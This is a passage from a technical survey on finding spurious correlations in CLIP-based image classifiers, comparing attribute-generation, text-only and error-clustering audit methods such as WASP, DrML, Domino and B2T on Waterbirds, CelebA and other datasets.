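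In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured how often such proposals are spurious. They studied systems that add visual attributes to class names to help models like CLIP recognise new classes. When asked what a mountain bike looks like, a language model listed wheels and a handle, but also trees and a road. For each attribute, the researchers looked at five images of the class with heatmaps of the model's activations, and judged by hand whether the attribute was part of the main object or separate from it in the background.

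They did this for ArGue, whose attributes come from a language model, and for CPL, which selects them from a large vocabulary. The figures are averages over four datasets (aircraft, scenes, flowers and textures), and the accuracies are for classes the systems had not trained on.

| Source of attributes | Spurious attributes (%) | Accuracy on new classes (%) | Accuracy after removing spurious attributes (%) |
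|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (ArGue) | 6.06 | 66.07 | 67.69 |
| Language model told to focus on the object | 5.76 | 66.33 | not reported |
| Vocabulary (CPL) | 5.72 | 65.30 | 67.66 |

Telling the language model to avoid spurious attributes had little effect. Tian and colleagues tried three instructions, such as "Only focus on ___ itself", at the beginning and at the end of the prompt. Averaged over the six combinations, the share of spurious attributes fell by only about a twentieth. One wording could have worked better than the average, and language models released since the study may follow such instructions more closely. The percentages also depend on the researchers' own judgements, which must have been difficult to make for the textures, since these often have no main object.

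An auditor has the opposite aim and needs the 6% that harm a recognition system as candidate shortcuts. The other 94% mostly describe the class, so asking what the object looks like is an inefficient way to find shortcuts. Asking about its usual surroundings should produce more.

Tian and colleagues go further and show the images to a language model that accepts pictures. They ask it to list everything visible in a photo, then to say which of these things are part of the object, and finally to describe the object in detail. Whatever is visible but not part of the object becomes a candidate, and a later scoring step keeps the candidates that weigh heavily in the tested model's decisions. For "personal laptop" this gave a mouse, coffee, a charger and a worktable, and for "apple pie" a fork, plates, a tablecloth and, less obviously, a dining car.

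The procedure needs images sorted by class, but not many. When Tian and colleagues used the resulting attributes to train three recognition systems, going from 16 to 64 images per class improved accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. The model's answers ranged from a single word to a whole paragraph, and some were refusals, so the researchers kept only bulleted answers of a suitable length.

### Removing duplicates and class words

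Automatically generated attribute lists contain near-duplicates. Of the 22 top phrases that WASP found for "landbird", 14 contain the word "forest", including "forest floor", "forest with trees" and "forest of trees". An auditor who tests only the top of such a list will test near-copies of one attribute and miss others. SpLiCE reduces this repetition by limiting cosine similarity to 0.9. YAKE limits similarity in spelling instead, so it can merge "tree" with "trees" but not "forest" with "woods". Tian and colleagues picked one term at random from pairs such as "ice surface" and "glacier".

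Merging similar phrases can also lose information. "Bamboo forest" and "forest" are close in meaning, but only "bamboo forest" identifies which of the two land backgrounds in Waterbirds is involved. It is probably better to keep all the phrases, group similar ones, and test one from each group first.

Words for the class itself are a different problem. A waterbird classifier should respond to "duck", so a high score for "duck" is no evidence of a shortcut. Without a filter, such words easily get through. Păduraru and colleagues report that Lg returned "seagull" for waterbirds and "blonde hair" for the class of people with blonde hair. Their own filter for WASP has two stages:

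1. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removes phrases that name an instance of a class.
2. A person supplies a search word for each class, such as "bird" for Waterbirds. The program looks this word up in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, and removes any word that lies above or below it.

The second stage removes "duck", a kind of bird, and "animal", a category that includes birds. It keeps "lake" because a lake is neither. Păduraru and colleagues call the remaining phrases class-neutral.

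On ImageNet they used only the WordNet stage. It left "avocado" among the top phrases for "guacamole" because avocado is an ingredient of guacamole, not a kind of it. "Osprey" stayed near the top for "bald eagle" because an osprey is a related bird but not an eagle. The filter also seems to delete single words from longer phrases, which leaves fragments such as "stovetop maker" for "coffeemaker". The language model stage might have caught some of these, but without it a person has to catch them.

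Zheng and colleagues use a filter that needs no dictionary. If a word appears in the captions of every training image of a class, or in none of them, they give it a score of zero for that class and exclude it. They reason that a word present in every caption, such as "bird", probably names the class object. But if every waterbird in the training set were on water, and every caption mentioned it, the same rule would exclude "water". The rule would therefore discard a shortcut when the training data does the least to stop the model from relying on it. It can also fail to exclude "bird" if a single caption omits the word.

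### Where the class ends

Păduraru and colleagues list "swimming" and "flying" among the spurious attributes for "waterbird". Neither is a kind of bird, so both pass the WordNet filter, but whether they are spurious is debatable.

"Swimming" could count as a spurious attribute because a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird, and a model that recognises waterbirds only when they are swimming will misclassify it. But swimming is typical of many waterbirds and rare among landbirds. Păduraru and colleagues define a spurious concept as one that is causally unrelated to the class, and swimming arguably doesn't fit that definition, since many waterbirds have bodies adapted to it.

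In the full list of phrases, the water seems to matter more than the behaviour. On WASP's measure of association with the class, "swimming in the water" scored 0.115 and "water" 0.106, but "swimming" alone scored only 0.078. The dataset was made by pasting cut-out birds onto backgrounds, so the captioner may write "swimming" whenever a bird appears in front of a lake. "Flying" is easier to rule out as a defining attribute of waterbirds because most landbirds fly too. The list for waterbirds has "flying over the water" and "flying over a pond", while the list for landbirds has "flying through a forest", so the background again seems to account for much of the association.

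Another filter, which keeps only nouns and adjectives, would probably remove both words before anyone considered them. Checking whether something is part of the object works for a fork beside an apple pie, but gives no clear answer for an action. None of these rules accounts for where people will use the model, which also affects whether relying on "swimming" does any harm.

Kim and colleagues leave the final judgement about a keyword to the user, and an auditor can apply the same principle when filtering. An unnecessary candidate requires only one more text embedding and a moment of reading, while a removed candidate never gets tested, so it makes sense to remove only clear class names automatically and keep doubtful words like "swimming" until their scores are available.

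## Testing a classifier with text alone

Once an auditor has a list of candidate attributes, they can find out which ones the classifier relies on without any test images, provided the classifier takes CLIP embeddings as input. DrML feeds the classifier sentences such as "a photo of a mallard in the bamboo forest". WASP compares the classifier's weights with the embeddings of attribute phrases. Both methods can work on classifiers trained on images, but neither reveals much about a zero-shot classifier, because its weights are text embeddings too.

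### Sentences as test cases

A slice is a set of inputs that have something in common, such as photographs of waterbirds in a bamboo forest, and on which an auditor evaluates the model separately. Zhang and colleagues search for slices with many errors in five steps:

1. The auditor lists the attributes. For Waterbirds these are 200 bird species and 4 places.
2. A program writes a sentence for every combination, which gives 800 sentences, and varies each one with CLIP's 80 prompt templates.
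3. CLIP's text encoder embeds the sentences, and the classifier processes them as if they were images.
4. The program averages the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class.
5. The program sorts the slices from worst to best and merges similar ones, such as all waterbird species in either kind of forest.

They tried this on three datasets where classifiers fail for different reasons. In Waterbirds, the type of bird correlates with the background. FairFace consists of photographs of faces, which the classifier sorts by gender. They resampled its training set to match the population of Montana, so 92.8% of the faces were White and 0.3% were Black. dSpritesV consists of simple coloured shapes, and the classifier has to tell triangles from squares after training only on orange triangles and green squares. The table compares the accuracy predicted from the texts with the accuracy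 on real images.

| Slice | Predicted from text (%) | Measured on images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6 | 32.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3 | 65.2 |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Landbirds on land | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Black faces | 91.3 | 90.0 |
| Indian faces | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Asian faces | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| White faces | 94.3 | 96.0 |
| Green triangles | 16.4 | 6.2 |
| Orange squares | 29.9 | 3.4 |
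| Pink triangles | 50.4 | 98.6 |
| Red triangles | 56.5 | 99.5 |

On Waterbirds, the text-based prediction was off by only 0.3 points for the worst group and by at most about 5 for the others, so an auditor could have found the failure without any test photographs of waterbirds on land. On FairFace, the ranking based on text correctly placed White faces first and Black faces last, but the predicted gap between them was 2.9 points, while the actual gap was 6.0.

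On dSpritesV, the text queries identified the two slices where the classifier fails, but they also produced false alarms. They predicted an accuracy of about 50% for pink triangles, but the classifier labeled almost all images of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles among the correctly identified slices because the classifier had never seen pink. The image results contradict this, since a gap in the training data matters only if it leads to errors.

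Part of the discrepancy may arise because the predicted figure is probably an average probability, while the image figure is the share of correct decisions. A classifier that gave every pink triangle a 55% chance of being a triangle would average only 55% but classify them all correctly. With two classes, a prediction near 50% may therefore mean only that the classifier is undecided about the text, so the auditor should check some images before reporting a failure.

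### How much the wording matters

The table shows only some of the slices. To check the method more broadly, Zhang and colleagues computed the rank correlation between text and image performance across the slices of each dataset, and repeated this as they improved the texts.

| Test inputs for each slice | Waterbirds | FairFace | dSpritesV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text, scored as right or wrong | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
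| One text, scored by probability | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| One fluent sentence, scored by probability | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 80 versions of the sentence, scored by probability | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 20 generated images, scored by probability | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Scoring by probability helps because a single text is either classified correctly or not, so scoring by accuracy would leave most slices tied. The largest gain on FairFace came from replacing a bare list of attributes, "{age adjective}, {race}, {gender}.", with "a photo of a {race} {age adjective} {gender}." The 80 templates added almost nothing after that. Texts also did better than pictures from a 2022 image generator, which sometimes drew Moscow's Red Square when prompted for a "red square". A current generator would probably do better.

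The improvement from 0.08 to 0.56 is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues needed FairFace images labelled for race, age and gender to see that their first texts were nearly useless. An auditor without labelled images would have received a ranked list of slices from the same texts, with no warning that the ranking was close to random.

The Waterbirds correlation may understate how well the texts predict accuracy. The dataset has about 1,200 validation images for 800 combinations of species and place, an average of 1.5 images per combination, so the measured accuracy of most slices is very noisy. Merging the combinations into four groups removes much of this noise, which may be why the predictions in the first table look much better than a correlation of 0.65 would suggest. This explanation does not work for dSpritesV, which has about 240 images for each of its 36 slices. Errors in the texts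 themselves, such as those for pink and red triangles, are the more likely cause there.

### The influence of a single attribute

A slice with many errors tells the auditor where the classifier fails, but not how much each attribute contributes. DrML measures this with the Shapley value, a way of dividing a total effect among several causes. Let $A$ be the set of attributes, let $F$ be a subset that leaves out attribute $a$, and let $p_c(F)$ be the average probability of class $c$ over sentences that mention the attributes in $F$. The influence of $a$ on class $c$ is

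$$s_c(a) = \sum_{F \subseteq A \setminus \{a\}} \frac{|F|!\,(|A|-|F|-1)!}{|A|!}\,\bigl[p_c(F \cup \{a\}) - p_c(F)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in probability from adding the attribute to the sentence. The fraction weights these changes so that the result is the average change over all possible orders of adding the attributes.

Take an invented example with two attributes, "ocean" and "boat". Suppose the average probability of "waterbird" is 0.40 for sentences with neither word, 0.70 with "ocean", 0.60 with "boat" and 0.75 with both. Each change has a weight of one half, so the influence of "ocean" is

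$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.70 - 0.40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - 0.60) = 0.225,$$

and the influence of "boat" is 0.125. Together they make up the full increase of 0.35. The averaging matters because "ocean" adds less when the sentence already mentions a boat. It is also expensive, since each new attribute doubles the number of subsets, so it suits a short list better than a vocabulary of thousands of words.

The four places in Waterbirds are mutually exclusive, so a sentence that puts one bird in both an ocean and a bamboo forest makes little sense. For "ocean", Zhang and colleagues describe a simpler comparison between "A photo of {species} on the ocean" and "A photo of {species}", averaged over species. The influence on "waterbird" was 0.31 for the ocean, 0.07 for the lake, −0.15 for the broadleaf forest and −0.19 for the bamboo forest. If all four figures are differences from the same sentence without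 a place, changing the place from the bamboo forest to the ocean raises the probability of "waterbird" by about 0.50.

The low figure for the lake is surprising, because lakes are also water backgrounds. The wording may partly explain it, since the dataset calls this place "lake natural", which is not normal English. An auditor who tested only that phrase could have concluded that water hardly matters.

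A low influence score doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across groups either. On FairFace, the largest reported influence on "female" was 0.02, for "very old", and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the classifier learned no obvious spurious correlation. Yet it was 6 points less accurate on Black faces than on White faces. The influence score averages over men and women, so if an attribute makes the classifier mistake some men for women and as many women for men, the two effects cancel. An auditor also needs the accuracy on each slice.

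### Reading the class weights

In WASP, Păduraru and colleagues train a linear probe on CLIP's image embeddings, without needing a sentence for every combination of class and attribute. The probe has one weight vector $w_k$ for each class, which starts as the text embedding $t_k$ of the class name. Training on class-labelled images moves the vectors. If most waterbirds in those images are on water, the vector for "waterbird" tends to move towards water.

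After training, the program embeds each phrase that survived the filter for class words. For a phrase $a$ with embedding $t_a$, the score for class $k$ is

$$s_{k,a} = w_k^\top t_a - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^\top t_a,$$

the similarity of the phrase to the class minus its lowest similarity to any class. With two classes, each phrase gets a positive score for the class it is closer to and zero for the other. On Waterbirds, "boat" scored 0.057 for "waterbird" and "forest" scored 0.047 for "landbird".

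The score is less selective when there are many classes. Păduraru and colleagues want phrases that are similar to one class and not to all the others, but subtracting the lowest similarity doesn't ensure this. On ImageNet, a phrase that is similar to 999 classes and dissimilar to one would score highly for all 999.

WASP presents analyzing weights as an alternative to analyzing predictions. For a linear classifier the two are closely related, because $w_k^\top t_a$ is the output for class $k$ when the text embedding $t_a$ is the input. WASP in effect gives the classifier the bare word "water", where DrML gives it a whole sentence about a bird. Bare phrases make it practical to test hundreds of attributes. However, "water" has no correct class, so WASP can show that the classifier associates water with waterbirds but can't predict its accuracy on any group. *CUBIC* (2025) describes a similar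 method for two classes, which compares a concept's text embedding with the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

The modality gap can also distort WASP's scores. If the class weights differ along the gap, every phrase shifts towards the same class. The CelebA results suggest this happened. For the class "non-blonde hair", "man" scored 0.123, but "person" scored 0.125, "large" 0.123 and "close" 0.121. None of the last three has an obvious connection with dark hair, so most of each score is probably an offset that all the phrases share.

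WASP listed no shortcut for blonde hair, which Păduraru and colleagues consider correct because, they argue, feminine features don't push the model towards either class. But a shared offset could also produce an empty list by moving every phrase, including feminine ones, to the non-blonde side. Subtracting the score of "woman" from that of "man" would remove the offset and directly test whether the model depends on gender.

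### Where to cut the list

An auditor also has to decide how many of the ranked phrases to keep. WASP first smooths the scores with a moving average over $r$ neighbouring phrases. This leaves $p$ smoothed scores $\bar{s}_1, \dots, \bar{s}_p$ in descending order. It then draws a straight line from the first score to the last, and cuts where the scores fall furthest below the line:

$$m = \lfloor r/2 \rfloor + \arg\max_i \left( \bar{s}_1 - i\,\frac{\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_p}{p-1} - \bar{s}_i \right).$$

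The program keeps the top $m$ phrases. Suppose there are five scores, 0.11, 0.10, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, and no smoothing. A straight line from the first score to the last passes through 0.06 at the third position, where the score is 0.04. The score is furthest below the line there, so $m = 3$.

The cut-off rule adapts to lists of different lengths. Păduraru and colleagues tested it by adding the selected phrases to CLIP's zero-shot prompts. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 50.3% with the adaptive cut-off and 46.3% with a fixed 30 phrases per class. But the rule only compares the scores with each other, so it selects something from any ranked list, even if every score is noise. A phrase above the cut-off therefore needs further testing to confirm that it is a shortcut.

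### Training data without counterexamples

Text-based tests should be most valuable when the data contain no counterexample images, because methods that rely on a classifier's errors, such as B2T, then have none that would reveal the spurious feature. Păduraru and colleagues created this situation by removing the rare groups from the standard datasets.

They tested WASP's phrases indirectly, by retraining the linear classifier with a penalty for relying on them. For each listed phrase $b$ and $N$ classes, the penalty is proportional to

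$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(w_k^\top t_b - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j^\top t_b\right)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when the phrase is equally similar to every class. If the phrases describe real shortcuts, the penalty should improve accuracy on the groups that were missing from training. The controls used random phrases from the same filtered list and phrases from Lg, an earlier method that gets candidates from a language model.

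| Training | Waterbirds worst group (%) | Waterbirds average (%) | CelebA worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2 | 72.7 | 9.6 |
| Group DRO | 38.9 | 71.2 | 8.1 |
| Penalty on random phrases | 46.6 | 75.3 | 9.4 |
| Penalty on Lg's phrases | 50.4 | 76.6 | 8.3 |
| Penalty on WASP's phrases | 57.9 | 79.8 | 10.4 |

Group DRO can't help here because each class has only one group left, so there is no rare group to give more weight to. Using WASP's phrases raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14.7 points over ordinary training and by 11.3 points over random phrases, which is the fairer comparison. The gain over random phrases suggests that WASP's ranking picks out phrases the classifier depends on, even though no image in the training or validation sets exposes the dependence.

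The CelebA results are much weaker. The gain over ordinary training is less than one point, and the classifier still misclassifies about nine in ten images in the worst group. Either WASP missed the phrases that matter or the penalty was too weak to stop the classifier from using them, and the experiment doesn't show which. Păduraru and colleagues also needed attribute labels to measure these accuracies, so an auditor without them could apply the penalty but not check whether it had worked.

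### Classifiers outside the joint space

DrML and WASP require a classifier that runs on CLIP embeddings, but many deployed models have their own image encoder. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for auditing such models, called LaVMD. It trains an adapter, a small network that converts CLIP's embedding of an image into the features that the audited model computes for the same image. This training requires images but no labels. The auditor can then pass a sentence through CLIP's text encoder, the adapter and the audited model's last layer. Llama 2, a language model, supplies the candidate attributes. An attribute is suspect if adding it to a sentence about a class raises the model's error rate.

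The method found "man" and "beard" for blond hair in CelebA, but also "blue" and "grin", which could be new shortcuts or noise. Jiang and colleagues scored the method by using each suspect attribute to search the test images of a class and counting how many of the top ten results came from the group that breaks the correlation. The best-matching attribute scored 95% on Waterbirds, where random choice gives 50%, 100% on CelebA, and 56% on NICO++, a dataset of animals, plants and other objects in six contexts. The measure is lenient because only one of the 36 attributes per class has to match well.

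The adapter adds its own errors. Jiang and colleagues compared the audited model's accuracy on images with the adapted text version's accuracy on sentences in each group. The average difference ranged from 3.6 to 21.7 points on CelebA and from 17.6 to 27.3 on NICO++, depending on the adapter's design, and was larger still with a linear adapter. An error of 20 points could easily hide a real shortcut or make a false one appear. Choosing the best adapter by this measure again requires images with attribute labels.

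Alignment can work well for simpler purposes. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) reports that ready-made vision encoders became strong zero-shot classifiers after alignment with CLIP, and sometimes did better than CLIP's own image encoder. But an auditor needs the aligned model to make the same mistakes as the original, and good average accuracy doesn't establish that it does.

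### When the class weights are words too

The methods so far audit a classifier that has learned from images. Text alone can't show whether CLIP itself relies on a shortcut when it works as a zero-shot classifier. As Radford and colleagues point out, the text encoder generates this classifier's weights. Feeding the classifier another sentence therefore only compares two sentences.

WASP's formula makes the problem easy to see. Before training, each weight vector $w_k$ equals the text embedding $t_k$ of the class name, and the score becomes

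$$s_{k,a} = t_k^\top t_a - \min_{k'} t_{k'}^\top t_a.$$

Every term is now a similarity between two texts. A high score for "water" would mean that CLIP's text encoder places "water" closer to "waterbird" than to "landbird", which is unsurprising because "water" and "waterbird" are similar in spelling and meaning. The formula doesn't use the image encoder, so replacing it with an untrained network would leave the score unchanged.

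Two models can get identical text scores and still behave differently. Suppose, for example, that the embeddings have two coordinates, one for the kind of bird (positive for waterbirds) and one for the background (positive for water). The text "waterbird" is embedded as (0.8, 0.6) and "landbird" as (−0.8, −0.6). Image encoder A responds mainly to the bird, and image encoder B mainly to the background.

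| Input | Embedding | "Waterbird" score minus "landbird" score |
|---|---|---|
| The text "on water" | (0, 1) | 1.20 |
| A waterbird on land, encoder A | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.56 |
| A waterbird on land, encoder B | (0.28, −0.96) | −0.70 |

The text test gives 1.20 for both models, but the model with encoder A classifies the bird correctly and the model with encoder B gets it wrong. The score does show that the class weights have a water component, without which the background couldn't affect the decision in this example. How much the background affects the decision depends on how strongly the images vary along that component, which the text test doesn't measure.

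CLIP's encoders were trained together, so its text embeddings reflect to some extent what the image encoder responds to. But comparing two texts can still give a different result from comparing an image with a text. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings alone can tell which attribute belongs to which object, with a test accuracy of 96% on one synthetic dataset, against 12% for guessing. The text embeddings also contain this information. CLIP nevertheless tends to lose it when matching images with texts, and comparing two texts would not reveal the loss.

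When a classifier is trained on images, the images help determine its weights. The proposition about transfer from images to texts assumes such training, so it doesn't support a text-only test of a zero-shot classifier. Even after training, part of WASP's score may still come from the class name. An auditor can remove this part by computing $(w_k - t_k)^\top t_a$, which measures how far training moved the weights for class $k$ towards the phrase and so indicates how much of the score the training data added. The full score is still the better guide to what the classifier does now.

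Classifiers that use text embeddings as weights are not trained on a particular dataset, and *From What to How* (2025) found them more robust to a specific dataset's spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on image embeddings. They can still have shortcuts from pretraining. Păduraru and colleagues tested a large version of CLIP (ViT-L/14) with plain prompts and measured a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of only 35.2% on Waterbirds. To look for shortcuts in a model that has had no further training, an auditor has to compare the text queries with real image embeddings, but the images do not need attribute labels.

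## Comparing attributes with errors on class-labelled images

With class labels, an auditor knows which images a model gets wrong. If a waterbird classifier relies on water, most of the waterbirds it misclassifies should be on land. A phrase such as "in a forest" should then match those images better than it matches the waterbirds the model gets right. Several methods search for such phrases without attribute labels. Most use only the model's predictions, so they also work on zero-shot CLIP and on classifiers with their own image encoder, where tests with text alone are weak.

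Comparing two sets of images also works well in the joint embedding space, because the part of the modality gap common to both sets cancels and much of the noise in single images averages out.

### Clustering the errors

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method of the same name that clusters images by appearance and error together, then names each cluster:

1. CLIP embeds every image in a held-out set.
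2. A mixture model sorts the images into 25 clusters. Each cluster has an average embedding, a spread, a distribution of class labels and a distribution of predictions.
3. The program keeps the clusters where the labels and the predictions differ most.
4. For each of these clusters, it picks the phrase that best fits the difference between the cluster and its class.

The mixture model maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,\bigl[P(y_i \mid S_j)\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)\bigr]^{\gamma},$$

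where $S_j$ is cluster $j$, $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its class label and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction. A larger $\gamma$ gives errors more weight than appearance. Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma = 10$, and they suggest lowering it if the images in a cluster have nothing visible in common.

The program names a cluster by subtracting the average embedding of the class from the average embedding of the cluster, then picking the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the difference. Without the subtraction, a cluster of waterbirds in a forest could get the name "bird".

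Domino was tested on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case included a trained model and a known slice of the data on which the model did badly, because the slice was rare in training, because many of its labels were wrong, or because it broke a correlation between the class and an attribute. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the tests also measured how often the slice's true name, or a dictionary synonym, ranked first among thousands of phrases.

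| Why the model did badly on the slice | True name ranked first (%) | True name in the top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in training | 34.7 | 57.4 |
| Broke a correlation | 41.0 | 55.4 |
| Wrong labels | 39.0 | 48.7 |

Only the cases with a correlation involve a shortcut. An auditor who read ten phrases for each of these cases would have missed the exact name in almost half of them. The measure is somewhat strict, because a related word such as "lake" for "water" would probably count as a miss but still help an auditor.

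Clustering seems to add little when the problem is a shortcut. On the photographs with a correlation, Domino's mixture model did worse than a baseline that sorts images by their true and predicted classes. This makes sense because, if a model relies on water, the waterbirds it classifies as landbirds are already mostly birds on land. Clustering is more useful for rare subtypes, which can be hidden among many unrelated errors.

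The text encoder also matters less for finding a slice than for naming it. In tests of trained models on photographs, CLIP embeddings worked no better than embeddings from BiT, a network trained on images alone. Both beat the audited model's own features by nearly 15 points in precision, though the gap was much smaller for correlations. A model that relies on an attribute has to represent it, so its own features can reveal the slice.

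### A boundary between right and wrong

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a single direction that separates a class's errors from its correct predictions. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places a flat boundary between two sets of points with as wide a margin as possible. The points are CLIP embeddings of held-out images, and the SVM predicts whether the audited model classifies each image correctly:

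$$h(x) = w^\top x + b.$$

A negative value predicts an error. The vector $w$ is at right angles to the boundary, so moving an image against $w$ makes an error more likely according to the SVM. To read this direction as text, they take a plain reference caption with embedding $r$, such as "a photo of a person", and a more specific caption with embedding $c$, and compute

$$w^\top \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r \rVert}.$$

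The caption with the most negative value describes the hardest images. Subtracting $r$ isolates the effect of the extra words. The comparison phrase serves the same purpose in an attribute score.

One test of the method used a version of CelebA where the task was to tell old faces from young ones. The training data had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. The classifier was right on 90% of old men and 92% of young women, but on only 54% of old women and 57% of young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images the SVMs flagged as errors. Ranking images by the classifier's own confidence found these two groups less reliably.

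The top three captions for hard "old" faces all described "a young woman", with an oval face, heavy makeup or brown hair. Those for hard "young" faces described "a man", for instance one without a beard. Gender is easy to read from these captions, but the list of about 300 candidates came from CelebA's own attributes, so it was certain to include the right answer. The word "young" in the captions for old faces suggests that some errors were old people who look young, which is a difficulty with the class itself and not a shortcut. A single direction mixes these errors with those caused by a shortcut.

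Domino also found gender on the same task, but gave its clusters odder names, such as "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of a compelling man". However, it can return several clusters for one class, while Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies only the most prominent failure.

The SVM's accuracy on held-out images also indicates whether the errors have a pattern. If they are scattered, no flat boundary can separate them from the correct predictions. When Jain and colleagues strengthened the correlation between age and gender in the training data, the SVMs' accuracy rose. An auditor should check this accuracy before reading the captions, since some caption will rank highest even if the errors have no pattern.

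A consistent error pattern can also have a cause other than a shortcut. Another experiment removed three-quarters of the images of one subtype, such as beavers, from each of 20 broad categories in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. Of the five captions for each category, the one for the reduced subtype ranked first in 80% of categories, compared with 20% expected by chance. The models failed on beavers because they had seen too few of them, not because they relied on a misleading feature.

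Sometimes the images are easier to interpret than the text. For a classifier that detects effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, the healthy images that the SVM flagged were blurrier and darker than the others. Many were taken with the beam passing from front to back. The usual back-to-front position gives clearer images but requires a patient who can stand. Front-to-back images made up 38% of the X-rays without effusion, 55% of the classifier's errors on them and 60% of the flagged images. The classifier may therefore treat the position as a sign of illness. A list of ordinary captions would be unlikely to mention the position.

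### Scoring keywords from captions

Domino and failure directions choose from a list of phrases prepared in advance. B2T gets its phrases from the errors themselves. For each class, it captions the misclassified images, extracts recurring keywords, and scores each one by how much better it matches the errors than the correct predictions. If $a$ is a keyword, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{right}}$ are the misclassified and correctly classified images of the class, and all embeddings have length 1, the score is

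$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{wrong}}} x^\top t_a \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{right}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{right}}} x^\top t_a.$$

The second step is needed because captions of the errors also contain words that fit every image of the class. "Bird" is common in the captions of misclassified waterbirds, but it matches the correctly classified ones equally well, so its score is about 0. "Bamboo" scores 2.85 because bamboo is in the background of many misclassified waterbirds and few correctly classified ones.

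Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so the printed scores must have been multiplied by some factor. Kim and colleagues don't give the factor, but 100 is plausible. In that case, a score of 2.85 could mean an average cosine of 0.2385 with the misclassified images and 0.2100 with the correctly classified ones. The differences are small because all image-text cosines in CLIP fall within a narrow range.

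A high-scoring attribute describes images on which the shortcut fails, rather than the shortcut itself. For example, "man" scores highly for the class "blond" because the classifier relies on the person being a woman and so fails on blond men. Kim and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but it is easy to forget when reading a list of "bias keywords".

B2T and Domino are closer than they look. Suppose that a Domino cluster contains exactly the misclassified images of one class, and that the model's error rate on the class is $e$. Let $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\mu_{\text{right}}$ be the average embeddings of the misclassified and correctly classified images of the class. The class average is then $e\mu_{\text{wrong}} + (1-e)\mu_{\text{right}}$, and subtracting it from the cluster average gives

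$$\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \bigl[e\mu_{\text{wrong}} + (1-e)\mu_{\text{right}}\bigr] = (1-e)(\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}).$$

This is B2T's comparison multiplied by a constant, so both methods would rank any given set of phrases in the same order. For a shortcut that accounts for most of a class's errors, the methods differ mainly in where their phrases come from.

### What the score measures

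To check the score, Kim and colleagues compare it with what they call subgroup accuracy. They rank the images of a class by their similarity to a keyword and compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct image is more similar to the keyword than a randomly chosen misclassified one. The AUROC is 0.29 for "bamboo", so the misclassified image is more similar in 71% of pairs. It is close to 0.5 for "bird", as for a random ranking. Across the waterbird keywords, the correlation between the score and the AUROC is −0.95, which they take as evidence that the score reflects the severity of the bias.

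The correlation between the score and the AUROC shows that a few extreme images do not distort the averages much, but not that the keyword describes the errors correctly. The score is the difference between the average similarity of the errors and that of the correct predictions, and the AUROC compares the same similarities by rank. The two would therefore correlate strongly even if CLIP's similarities to "bamboo" were unrelated to whether the images contain bamboo.

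The full keyword lists give an accuracy for each keyword, apparently measured on the images whose captions contain it. This accuracy doesn't depend on CLIP similarity, so it provides a more independent check on the score. For waterbirds, accuracy is 75.6% overall, 61.5% with "forest" and 35.7% with "branch", so the highest-scoring keywords mark difficult images. But over all 20 keywords, the correlation between score and accuracy is only about −0.06 for waterbirds and −0.57 for landbirds. Two waterbird keywords, "area" and "great bird", have 0% accuracy and negative scores, and probably occur in only a few captions. Without them, the waterbird correlation is about −0.40. The score therefore seems better at picking out the main backgrounds than at ranking the other keywords.

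The score is also a poor measure of how many errors a model makes. Kim and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained by Group DRO, which greatly improves accuracy on rare groups. "Man" and "bamboo" disappeared from the keywords, as they should, and "seagull" fell from 3.10 to 1.85. But "forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97. If a model misclassifies just ten images and all ten show a forest, "forest" scores about as highly as it would with a hundred such images. An auditor should therefore report accuracy as well as the score.

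The scale depends on the model that computes the similarities. The table gives some of the scores Kim and colleagues obtained with four vision-language models. OpenCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on public data.

| Class and keyword | CLIP | OpenCLIP | BLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond: "man" | 1.06 | 2.23 | 1.19 | 4.04 |
| Blond: "face" | −0.28 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.46 |
| Waterbird: "bamboo forest" | 3.61 | 4.68 | 5.22 | 9.85 |
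| Waterbird: "bird" | −0.09 | 0.67 | −0.03 | −0.70 |

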